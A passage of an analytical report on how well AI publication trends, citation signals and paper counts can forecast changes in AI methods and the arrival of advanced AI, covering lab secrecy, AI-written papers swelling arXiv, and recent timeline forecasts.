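Zhou and colleagues blocked papers from after 2023 for systems that could search the literature, but could only tell the others to ignore later evidence. They accept that some systems may have remembered how the topics developed, and treat those scores as optimistic. Li and colleagues also restricted what the models could read during the test, but say this cannot rule out earlier exposure to the target papers. Memory does not seem to explain their results, because Qwen3.5, which was released in 2026 and could have seen many of those papers, scored lowest.

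Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by separately scoring events from before and after each model's training cutoff and removing the names of new methods from the questions. GPT-5.4 chose the right method 83% of the time for events before the cutoff and 79% for events after it. Its yes-or-no answers were close to chance in both periods. Ajith and colleagues found similarly small differences when models tried to write the abstracts of real papers. The models apparently remember few individual results well enough to use them.

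A model's poor recall of individual papers is less reassuring when the forecast concerns the dominant approach. A model that has forgotten a particular abstract will still have learned that diffusion models replaced generative adversarial networks, because that fact appears in thousands of later documents. Asking it in 2026 to predict the leading image generators of 2022 from the papers of 2019 would be close to worthless as a test, even if it did badly on questions about single papers.

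A forecasting model can also pick up later information through one of its components. In *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), a neural network ranked papers from 2021 by how many citations they would collect in five years, using only the title, abstract and date. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.62. The network was trained only on citations available by 2021, but its inputs were numerical summaries of the papers produced by a Llama language model, and the first Llama models appeared in 2023. Those summaries could reflect which subjects later became important.

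Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid the problem, and Wu and colleagues have begun to collect them. For one, they asked the models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026 and reached 83% the next month, earlier than every model had predicted.

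## Whether public papers still show what leading laboratories do

Forecasts of AI research based on trend lines, citation clusters or language models all rely on public papers. They can detect a change in the best systems only if the people who build those systems still publish, and only if a paper from 2026 is roughly comparable to one from 2020. Both conditions hold less well than they used to.

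### What laboratories hold back

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the sources of its training text. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test scores but withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a language model built on the transformer and further trained on human feedback. The omissions therefore mattered little to readers who only wanted to know which family of methods the best system in 2023 belonged to. They would have mattered far more if OpenAI had switched to a different family.

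Google DeepMind has a long record of publishing but has reportedly become stricter about what it releases. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times that new vetting had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the company holds back papers it considers strategic for six months, and quotes a researcher there: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers block some papers outright, including those with sensitive information about Gemini models and those that compare Gemini unfavourably with competitors. All three accounts rely on one newspaper report with unnamed sources, and none gives the number of papers affected.

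Such a policy would barely change keyword counts. If a laboratory had withheld 100 papers in 2024, the total at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied would have been less than 1% lower. Methods that rely on citations would be affected more, because a few laboratories write many of the papers that others build on. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, reported that DeepMind alone was responsible for 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022. DeepMind has since merged with Google's other main AI group, which ranked even higher. A six-month delay would also reduce a forecaster's usual warning, which Khanbayov and Kurban estimate at one to three years, by between a sixth and a half.

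### Reasoning models before and after o1

The shift to reasoning models is the best test so far, because the company that made the breakthrough kept its method secret. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. But it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

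Much of the groundwork was already public:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | STaR, a Stanford and Google method: a model writes out its reasoning, and developers retrain it on the attempts that reached the right answer |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's "Let's Verify Step by Step", on training a model to grade each step of a solution |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduces GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in a paper on mathematics |
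| July 2024 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has a reasoning project called Strawberry, which one source compares to STaR |
| September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model with a paper on how it trained it |

The counts also rose before o1. The five conferences' deadlines for 2024 fell between September 2023 and May 2024, so all 47 of that year's papers labelled "reasoning", up from none in 2023, were submitted before o1 came out. This was a real early signal, and most of the papers were public by the summer, but it was faint. The 47 papers made up 0.3% of the year's total, the label covers several kinds of work, and many small topics were rising at the same time. Citations, meanwhile, were drawing attention to Mamba.

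Reading the papers would have helped more than counting them, but a reader in mid-2024 could not have known that reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning would improve so much with scale. OpenAI learned this by spending the money to try it. The leak about its Strawberry project was probably more informative than any paper that summer, because it showed which published ideas a leading laboratory had chosen to pursue.

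Papers followed quickly after the release. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 13,388 papers selected by users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between May 2023 and April 2026. In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement-learning papers mentioned RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used for R1. In GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and the training reinforces those that score better than the group's average. For mathematics, a program can score each attempt by checking the final answer, so nobody has to rate it.

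GRPO had been published almost a year before R1 made it famous. By mid-2025, reinforcement learning was the top topic in the collection, about nine months after o1 and five after R1. That is much faster than the three years between GPT-3 and the jump in language-model papers. But the two figures come from different sources, and preprints that people vote for on the day they appear will always reflect a change sooner than conference proceedings.

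The collection also holds only 2% to 3% of arXiv, and people tend to vote for work that others are already discussing, so it shows what the field has noticed better than it reveals overlooked work. Some other findings from the collection would mislead a forecaster. Du and colleagues sort topics into the phases of the "hype cycle", a popular chart in which expectations of a technology rise, collapse and partly recover. Their rules put large language models in the "trough of disillusionment" because the topic's share has fallen from its peak, even though the number of papers is still growing and the leading systems are all language models.

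They also report that the median topic takes eight months to peak and then loses half its share within a month. Some of this drop is probably noise, because topics qualify with as few as 15 papers. A topic that usually has two papers a month and happens to have four in its best month will fall by half the next month without any loss of interest.

### Whether secrecy hides the approach or only the details

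One reason to still trust the public record is that outsiders waited only four months for a working method of building a model like o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) along with its method, and reported scores close to o1's. Developers who release their weights want others to build on their models, so they have good reason to explain them. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. *Red-hot topics in AI research*, from Georgetown's ETO, calls the field's research culture "remarkably open", but adds that parts of it may be starting to shift.

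DeepSeek's R1 paper, published four months after OpenAI announced o1, is strong evidence that public sources still show which approach leads. OpenAI named reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning on the day it announced o1, and DeepSeek then showed that the combination worked. The paper is weaker evidence that publications give early warning of a change. R1 showed one way to build such a model, and OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 works the same way. The four-month gap also depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish. If the next change of approach needs far more computing power than R1 did, open developers may not be able to reproduce it so soon.

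### How AI-written papers swell the counts

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of new limits. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two.

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, fitted a growth trend to the monthly totals and found two breaks. The first came in 2022 and reflects the boom in AI research itself. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by 47% a year, while the number outside computer science kept growing at about 8%. The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Since then, the number of papers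 outside computer science has been 17% above its earlier trend.

Mathematics changed most, going from 3,945 papers posted without a computer science listing in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of that growth to a larger number of authors, not to a few people posting dozens of papers each. Single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% in the first nine months of 2026. Contaldi's evidence is circumstantial, resting on timing and the pattern across fields. But the fields that grew most are those in which a person can finish a paper at a desk, and experimental particle physics showed no similar move to single authors. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi thinks would otherwise have taken at least a week.

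AI categories show no comparable break in 2026. The artificial intelligence category grew by 43% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 41% a year earlier. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who counts AI topics on arXiv, though such fast growth could hide a modest extra rise.

Conference submissions, by contrast, have grown. ICLR, one of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban use, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. STOC itself had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665, even though the committee had limited each author to five submissions. The committee says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area.

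This growth distorts raw counts the most. Khanbayov and Kurban forecast that the number of papers on certain topics will triple between 2025 and 2028. If ICLR accepts the same fraction of submissions in 2027 as it did in 2025, a topic that keeps its share there will have five times as many papers. If the other conferences grow the same way, counts for nearly every topic will surge, and the forecast will come true even if the topics it names gain no share of the field. Limits on space and reviewers may prevent this, but then acceptance rates will fall, and the counts will depend partly on which papers overworked reviewers accept.

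A subject's share of all papers corrects for overall growth only when every subject grows at the same rate. In September 2026 the artificial intelligence category had 6,008 of arXiv's 39,267 papers, or 15.3%. If mathematics had stayed at its level of a year before, the same 6,008 papers would have been 17.2%. Growth in mathematics therefore lowered AI's share by 11%, which is more than the 8% yearly rise that Klavans and colleagues treat as exceptional. Dividing by AI papers alone avoids this distortion, but analysts then have to agree on what counts as an AI paper. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's new limits, writes that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's growth rates imply a doubling. Contaldi counts each paper under every category it appears in, which may explain some of the gap.

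Bursts become easier to trigger as volume grows. In Kleinberg's model the charge for entering a burst stays fixed, while the evidence for one adds up paper by paper. Take a topic that usually has 1% of papers and reaches 1.5% this year, in a nine-year record with the burst rate set at twice the base rate:

| Papers this year | Papers on the topic | Saving from calling it a burst | Entry charge | Burst? |
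|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 60 | 1.6 | 2.2 | No |
| 8,000 | 120 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Yes |

The topic's share of papers is the same in both years, and the larger year counts as a burst only because it has more papers. Calling it a burst is wrong to the extent that the extra papers come from many people putting similar requests to the same few models, rather than from separate researchers who each judged that the topic matters.

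### AI's effect on wording

Many authors now use AI only for the writing. According to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), 20% of astronomy papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. These figures include papers in which a model only fixed the grammar of a single section. Estimates vary widely with the method, even for the same papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists estimates of up to 17.5% and up to 35% for arXiv computer science papers up to January 2024.

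Polished grammar does not change what a paper is about, so it should have little effect on topic models and citation clusters, but word counts are more vulnerable. In the astronomy papers, "delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell back towards its old level, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. A burst algorithm run on every word would flag all three. An analyst would easily discard those, but a model that rewrites abstracts may also prefer one name for a technique over another, and that shift would look just like a change in research. *Beyond Via* (2026), which had language models rewrite abstracts and write new titles for 2,000 arXiv papers, found that the models' wording still differs from people's.

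### New rules at arXiv and the conferences

arXiv has responded to the flood with a series of rules, each of which can leave its own mark on a trend line:

| Date | Rule | Likely effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need peer review first | Topics with many surveys lose papers |
| January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established one | Newcomers post later or elsewhere |
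| May 2026 | One-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI text | Some authors disappear for a year |
| October 2026 | Two new submissions per person per month | Some papers move to later months |

arXiv announced the first rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), in response to a wave of surveys. 404 Media quotes arXiv as calling them "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv still takes such papers once a journal or conference has accepted them, although 404 Media describes the change as a ban. Some will now go elsewhere, and the Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford's authors to deposit theirs there.

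The monthly totals show little immediate effect. According to *Article statistics for 2025*, new computer science papers fell 17%, from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November, but November had three fewer weekdays. The fall per weekday was only about 5%, which ordinary seasonal variation could explain. The rule was unlikely to remove most machine-written work. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), two detectors flagged 10% to 12% of a sample of 2025 physics papers as machine-written, and 91% of the flagged papers were not reviews. If computer science is similar, the rule mainly removes one type of paper, whether people or machines wrote it.

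The ban on unchecked text targets problems such as references to nonexistent papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints posted to four servers in 2025. Invented references do limited harm to citation clusters because they cannot link real papers to each other, but each one may have replaced a real citation.

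Moderation can also change a paper's date. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejections had risen and the number of papers held for review had risen faster. *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv numbers a paper by the month it is announced, which can be later than the month it was submitted. An analyst who reads dates from those numbers will place a paper held over the new year in the wrong year. If moderators hold papers on fashionable topics more often, those topics will appear to rise later than they did.

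The monthly limit seems to have had little effect at first. By 23 October 2026, arXiv had already received 14% more papers than in all of October 2025. Contaldi calculates that the limit could have affected at most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers, the share with an author who appeared on three or more that month.

Conference rules can instead increase the number of public papers. STOC required authors to post every 2027 submission to arXiv before the deadline of 2 November 2026. Theoretical computer science will probably show a spike in arXiv papers that autumn, partly because of the rule, though many authors would have posted their papers anyway.

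### Indicators that do not depend on papers

For reasoning models, product releases would have worked better than paper counts. By the end of February 2025, less than six months after o1, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI had each released one. The number of leading developers that have adopted an approach is a direct measure of what the best systems are built on, and it rose several months before reinforcement learning led the papers that Du and colleagues follow. However, this number can't be used to predict the first release, and it is reliable only while companies disclose what kind of model they are selling.

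Test scores would complement publication trends, and Papers with Code collected them for years. The site linked papers to their code and ranked methods on more than 1,500 leaderboards. It shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, though its data remains public. Its record therefore ends just as reasoning models were spreading. Hugging Face has since added a list of trending papers, and Niels, an engineer on its open-source team, began rebuilding the leaderboards in 2026 with AI agents, checking the results personally. Niels started with papers already known to hold top scores, which suits people who want the best current method, but a forecaster would also need data on promising methods that failed.

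The new site ranks trending papers by how quickly their code gains stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like. Stars arrive within days, far sooner than citations, but they are easy to give and favour tools that people can run at home. Download counts have a similar bias, since nobody can download o1. Either measure could show which open models other developers are building on, and so how fast a published method is spreading, but neither would have changed because of a method that OpenAI kept secret.

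Votes may be more useful for small topics. In the collection that Du and colleagues studied, the median paper received 13 votes. Papers on agents that operate a computer were still rare, but their median was 38. Attention to a topic may therefore grow before the number of papers does. Du and colleagues did not test whether topics with many votes per paper go on to grow, but this would be simple to test with their public data.

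Spending on computing power is harder for a company to hide, and it shows how much the company is willing to risk, but not on which approach, because the same chips train ordinary language models and reasoning models. How a company divides the spending would be more informative. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, which had until then taken most of the computing power. A forecaster who had seen laboratories shift their budgets toward reinforcement learning in early 2024 would have had better warning than any paper count could give, but companies rarely publish those figures, and xAI did so only when the model was finished.

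## What this implies for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive use publication data in three ways: they estimate how much effort goes into the field, forecast the data itself, and judge whether another approach will replace the present one. Only the last use needs early warning of a change, and so far the warnings are too inaccurate to affect a forecast much.

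### Paper counts as a measure of effort

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what probability someone should assign to artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not yet produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

The simplest version treats each year since 1956, when the field began, as an attempt that could have succeeded. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past results, puts the chance of success at 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule starts from a 50% chance in the very first year. Judging from other ambitious technologies, Davidson sets the first year's chance at 1 in 300 instead. After n failed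 years, the chance for the next is 1 ÷ (300 + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the 16 years to 2036 leaves a chance of success of

16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%.

This takes no account of how many people were working. In another version, an attempt is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI, so a fast-growing field makes more attempts each year. For a typical field Davidson assumes growth of 4.3% a year, the rate for US researchers from 1930 to 2014, which gives about 4.2 attempts a year. No source that Davidson reviewed gave the growth in AI researchers directly. Davidson's preferred substitute was the AI Index 2019, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% there are about 10.5 attempts a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The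 64 past years become 159, the 16 future years become 40, and the chance becomes

40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

Counting papers therefore doubled the estimate. The result is not very sensitive to the exact rate. Davidson's sources gave rates from 3% to 21% a year, which correspond to chances of 3.2% and 11%. Davidson's overall estimate, which includes a version based on computing power and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, is also 8%. Other reasonable inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

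Estimating growth in the number of AI researchers is probably the safest use of publication data, because it needs only the growth of the whole field and doesn't depend on how topics are labelled. But papers can stand in for researchers only if each researcher's output stays about the same. Suppose an analyst starting in 2026 took the 47% a year that Contaldi measured for arXiv's artificial intelligence category as growth in researchers, and projected it for ten years. Davidson's method would then give a nearly 12% chance of advanced AI by 2036, compared with 5% if growth were 11% a year. But the projection also implies 47 times as many researchers by 2036, which isn't credible. AI agents further weaken the link between papers and researchers, because they add research effort without adding researchers.

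Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, such as what AI systems can already do. Forecasters who consider such evidence now give far higher figures.

### Forecasting the paper counts themselves

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probability forecasts, has asked about arXiv counts for years. On one question (Metaculus, 2019), 42 people forecast how many AI papers would appear that year. Their median was 27,400, about 1% above the actual count of 27,050. The question opened in August, when more than half of the year's papers were already out, which made the count easier to predict.

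Forecasters did less well on questions about particular subfields. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Some were about how many papers on a given subfield would appear on arXiv by a certain date, and others were about test scores, computing power or economic measures. The forecasters overestimated the paper counts and underestimated the test scores.

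Fewer papers appeared than expected, so anyone using paper counts to measure AI progress would have inferred that progress was slower, when systems were actually improving faster than expected. Prieto also has doubts about this kind of question because the number of new papers over half a year may depend more on conference deadlines than on real growth.

The average score over all 69 questions was 0.70, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. Comparable questions across the site averaged 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Forecasts for two years ahead were no worse than those for under one year.

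Some forecasting questions will not be resolved for a while. Metaculus (2020) asked how many papers on few-shot learning (learning a task from a handful of examples) would appear on arXiv from 2020 through 2026, with a range that ended at 20,000. On a 2024 version of the page, forecasters gave a 47% chance that the answer would be above the range, and the last estimate was above it. The last estimate for reinforcement learning papers through 2030 was also above the top of that question's range, 50,000 (Metaculus, 2020). Language models may account for much of the few-shot count, because researchers now use "few-shot" for putting a few examples in a model's instructions. The count could therefore reflect a change of approach that isn't mentioned in the question.

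These questions are about the size of a subject that already has a name. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) is another example, and its last estimate was 7,121 papers for 2021 to 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) asked for the total number of AI papers in a single quarter. Even perfect answers would not show whether another approach is about to replace the present one.

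### What a warning sign is worth

A warning's likelihood ratio determines how far it should change a forecaster's probability. The ratio is how many times more often the warning appears when the event follows than when it does not. Khanbayov and Kurban tested the early-warning signature on 223 conference topics. It flagged 19 of the 30 topics that went on to surge (63.3%) and 52 of the 193 that did not (26.9%), so its likelihood ratio is 63.3 ÷ 26.9, or about 2.35.

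To apply the likelihood ratio, the forecaster turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability. Starting from the base rate of 13.5%, the odds rise from 0.155 to 0.366, a probability of about 27%, which equals the signature's precision.

If a topic has a 2% chance of replacing the dominant approach, meaning the one the best systems are built on, a flag would raise that chance to 4.6%, and the lack of a flag would lower it to 1%. The 2% is illustrative and too high for most topics, though reasonable for a strong candidate such as state space models. If exactly one of the 223 topics were going to take over, the average topic would have a 0.4% chance, and a flag would raise that to only 1%.

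The ratio may also be wrong for this purpose, since it describes topics that triple their paper count, and the signature may detect future replacements more reliably than ordinary surges. But the signature flags 32% of all topics, so even if it never missed a replacement, the ratio would be about 3.1 and the 2% would rise only to 6%.

Other methods have flagged fewer topics, so their flags could mean more:

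| Source of the flag | Likelihood ratio for a surge | A 2% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban, conference topics, 2022 | 2.35 | 4.6% |
| Klavans and colleagues, larger computing communities, 2014 | 13.5 | 22% |
| ETO's live forecasts | 1.1 to 3.6 | 2.2% to 6.8% |

The computing result would matter to forecasters if it held up, but a nearly identical formula did far worse in live use. ETO's figure is a range because its base rate is uncertain.

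Every ratio in the table is for growth in papers. Nobody has measured one for a change in the approach used in the best systems, and there have been too few such changes to measure it well.

### From a warning sign to an arrival date

A small model shows how much such evidence can matter to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI will arrive by some given year with a chance of 40% if present methods suffice and 15% if they do not. With w as the probability that present methods suffice,

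chance of arrival = w × 40% + (1 − w) × 15%.

All of these inputs are illustrative. With w at 50%, the chance of arrival is 27.5%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Chance of arrival | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| w rises from 50% to 55% | 28.75% | +1.25 points |
| w falls by 2.6 points, the most that the flag on a 2% candidate could justify | 26.9% | −0.6 points |
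| Evidence with a ratio of 2.35 bears directly on w, which rises to 70% | 32.5% | +5 points |
| The chance of arrival without present methods rises from 15% to 20% | 30% | +2.5 points |

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2.35 on whether present methods suffice would move the total by five points. But a flag on a growing topic gives little evidence on that question, and the probability it updates starts low.

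Paper counts alone can't settle even whether a forecaster should expect advanced AI sooner or later, because they don't show why researchers are changing approach. If researchers are moving to state space models because transformers are running into limits, the forecaster should lower w and expect advanced AI later. But if they are moving because the new models are better, advanced AI becomes more likely to arrive by another route and may come sooner. Replacing the transformer also would not show that transformers could never have led to advanced AI.

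### Expert opinion on the present approach

Surveys address w more directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. If a forecaster carelessly turned that into w = 24%, the chance of arrival in the model would fall from 27.5% to 21%, ten times the effect of the flag.

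A share of respondents is not a probability, though, since someone who answers "unlikely" may still think there is a one in four chance. Van der Weij also notes that the sample leaned towards universities, with 67% academics and 19% people from companies. And because the question was about scaling, a researcher could doubt that larger models are enough and still expect success from methods that build on them, such as the reinforcement learning used in reasoning models.

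The distinction also matters for reading more recent evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a long-running Stanford study that finds scaling is hitting limits. Five days earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing almost twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because METR judged that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration.

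Evidence from the last 18 months favours the present approach. An article from March 2025 predicted that four things would keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, reviewed that article in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) reports that all four have kept working so far and that most forecasters, Todd included, expected slower progress.

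### What current forecasts rest on

The best-known recent forecasts make little or no use of publication data. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

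Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many test results into one score and found that the score had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 points a year before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, which alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace.

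Lifland and colleagues then extended several measures to the point where AI could replace the researchers:

| What they extended | Projected date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research and development AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

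None of these measures counts papers, and the group's earlier updates did not rely on paper counts either. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete as the best single piece of evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding speed-ups and company revenue. The METR report also surprised the group. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive projection had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%.

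Papers could not have prevented that surprise because the evidence was inside one company, and some of it still is. According to 凤凰网, METR removed from the public version the details behind its judgement that computing power does not explain the acceleration.

For similar reasons, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moved from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. His essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's report, the speed at which AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's figure that Claude leads more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

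One of Patel's arguments does concern the literature. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already public. Patel expects AI to be very good at finding such combinations. If Patel is right, laboratories will use published ideas sooner after they appear, which will shorten any lead time that publication trends offer.

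Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the same chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep finding large improvements with a fixed amount of computing power. A rise in the number of papers on a new architecture would not settle that question, though experiments inside the laboratories might.

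Timing is another problem with adding publication trends to these forecasts. Khanbayov and Kurban flagged topics for 2026 to 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, advanced AI will arrive before anyone can finish scoring them. Erdil's median would leave time for several rounds of flags and corrections, so the trends are more useful to people who expect advanced AI to take longer.

### Reasons to watch the trends anyway

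Khanbayov and Kurban have published their code, and one analyst could rerun it after each year's conferences. Screening topics with the signature halves the number an analyst has to look through to find the same surges.

The time this saves would be well spent having experts consider questions that paper counts cannot answer. For state space models, these include whether they match transformers at the same cost, whether any advantage lasts as the models get larger, and whether any leading laboratory has adopted them. The answers could have a likelihood ratio far above 2.35. A forecasting site could also put these questions to its users, which would be more useful than asking how many papers will mention reinforcement learning by 2030.

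Trends can also help a forecaster decide how uncertain to be. Suppose research on several rivals to the present approach is growing at once and experts find the results promising. Since it is unclear whether this would make advanced AI arrive sooner or later, the forecaster might keep the same central date but give more probability to dates well before and well after it. This seems a better use of a weak signal than moving the date by a month or two. A forecaster who widens the range should also write down what would narrow it again, such as a leading laboratory releasing a model that does not use transformers.
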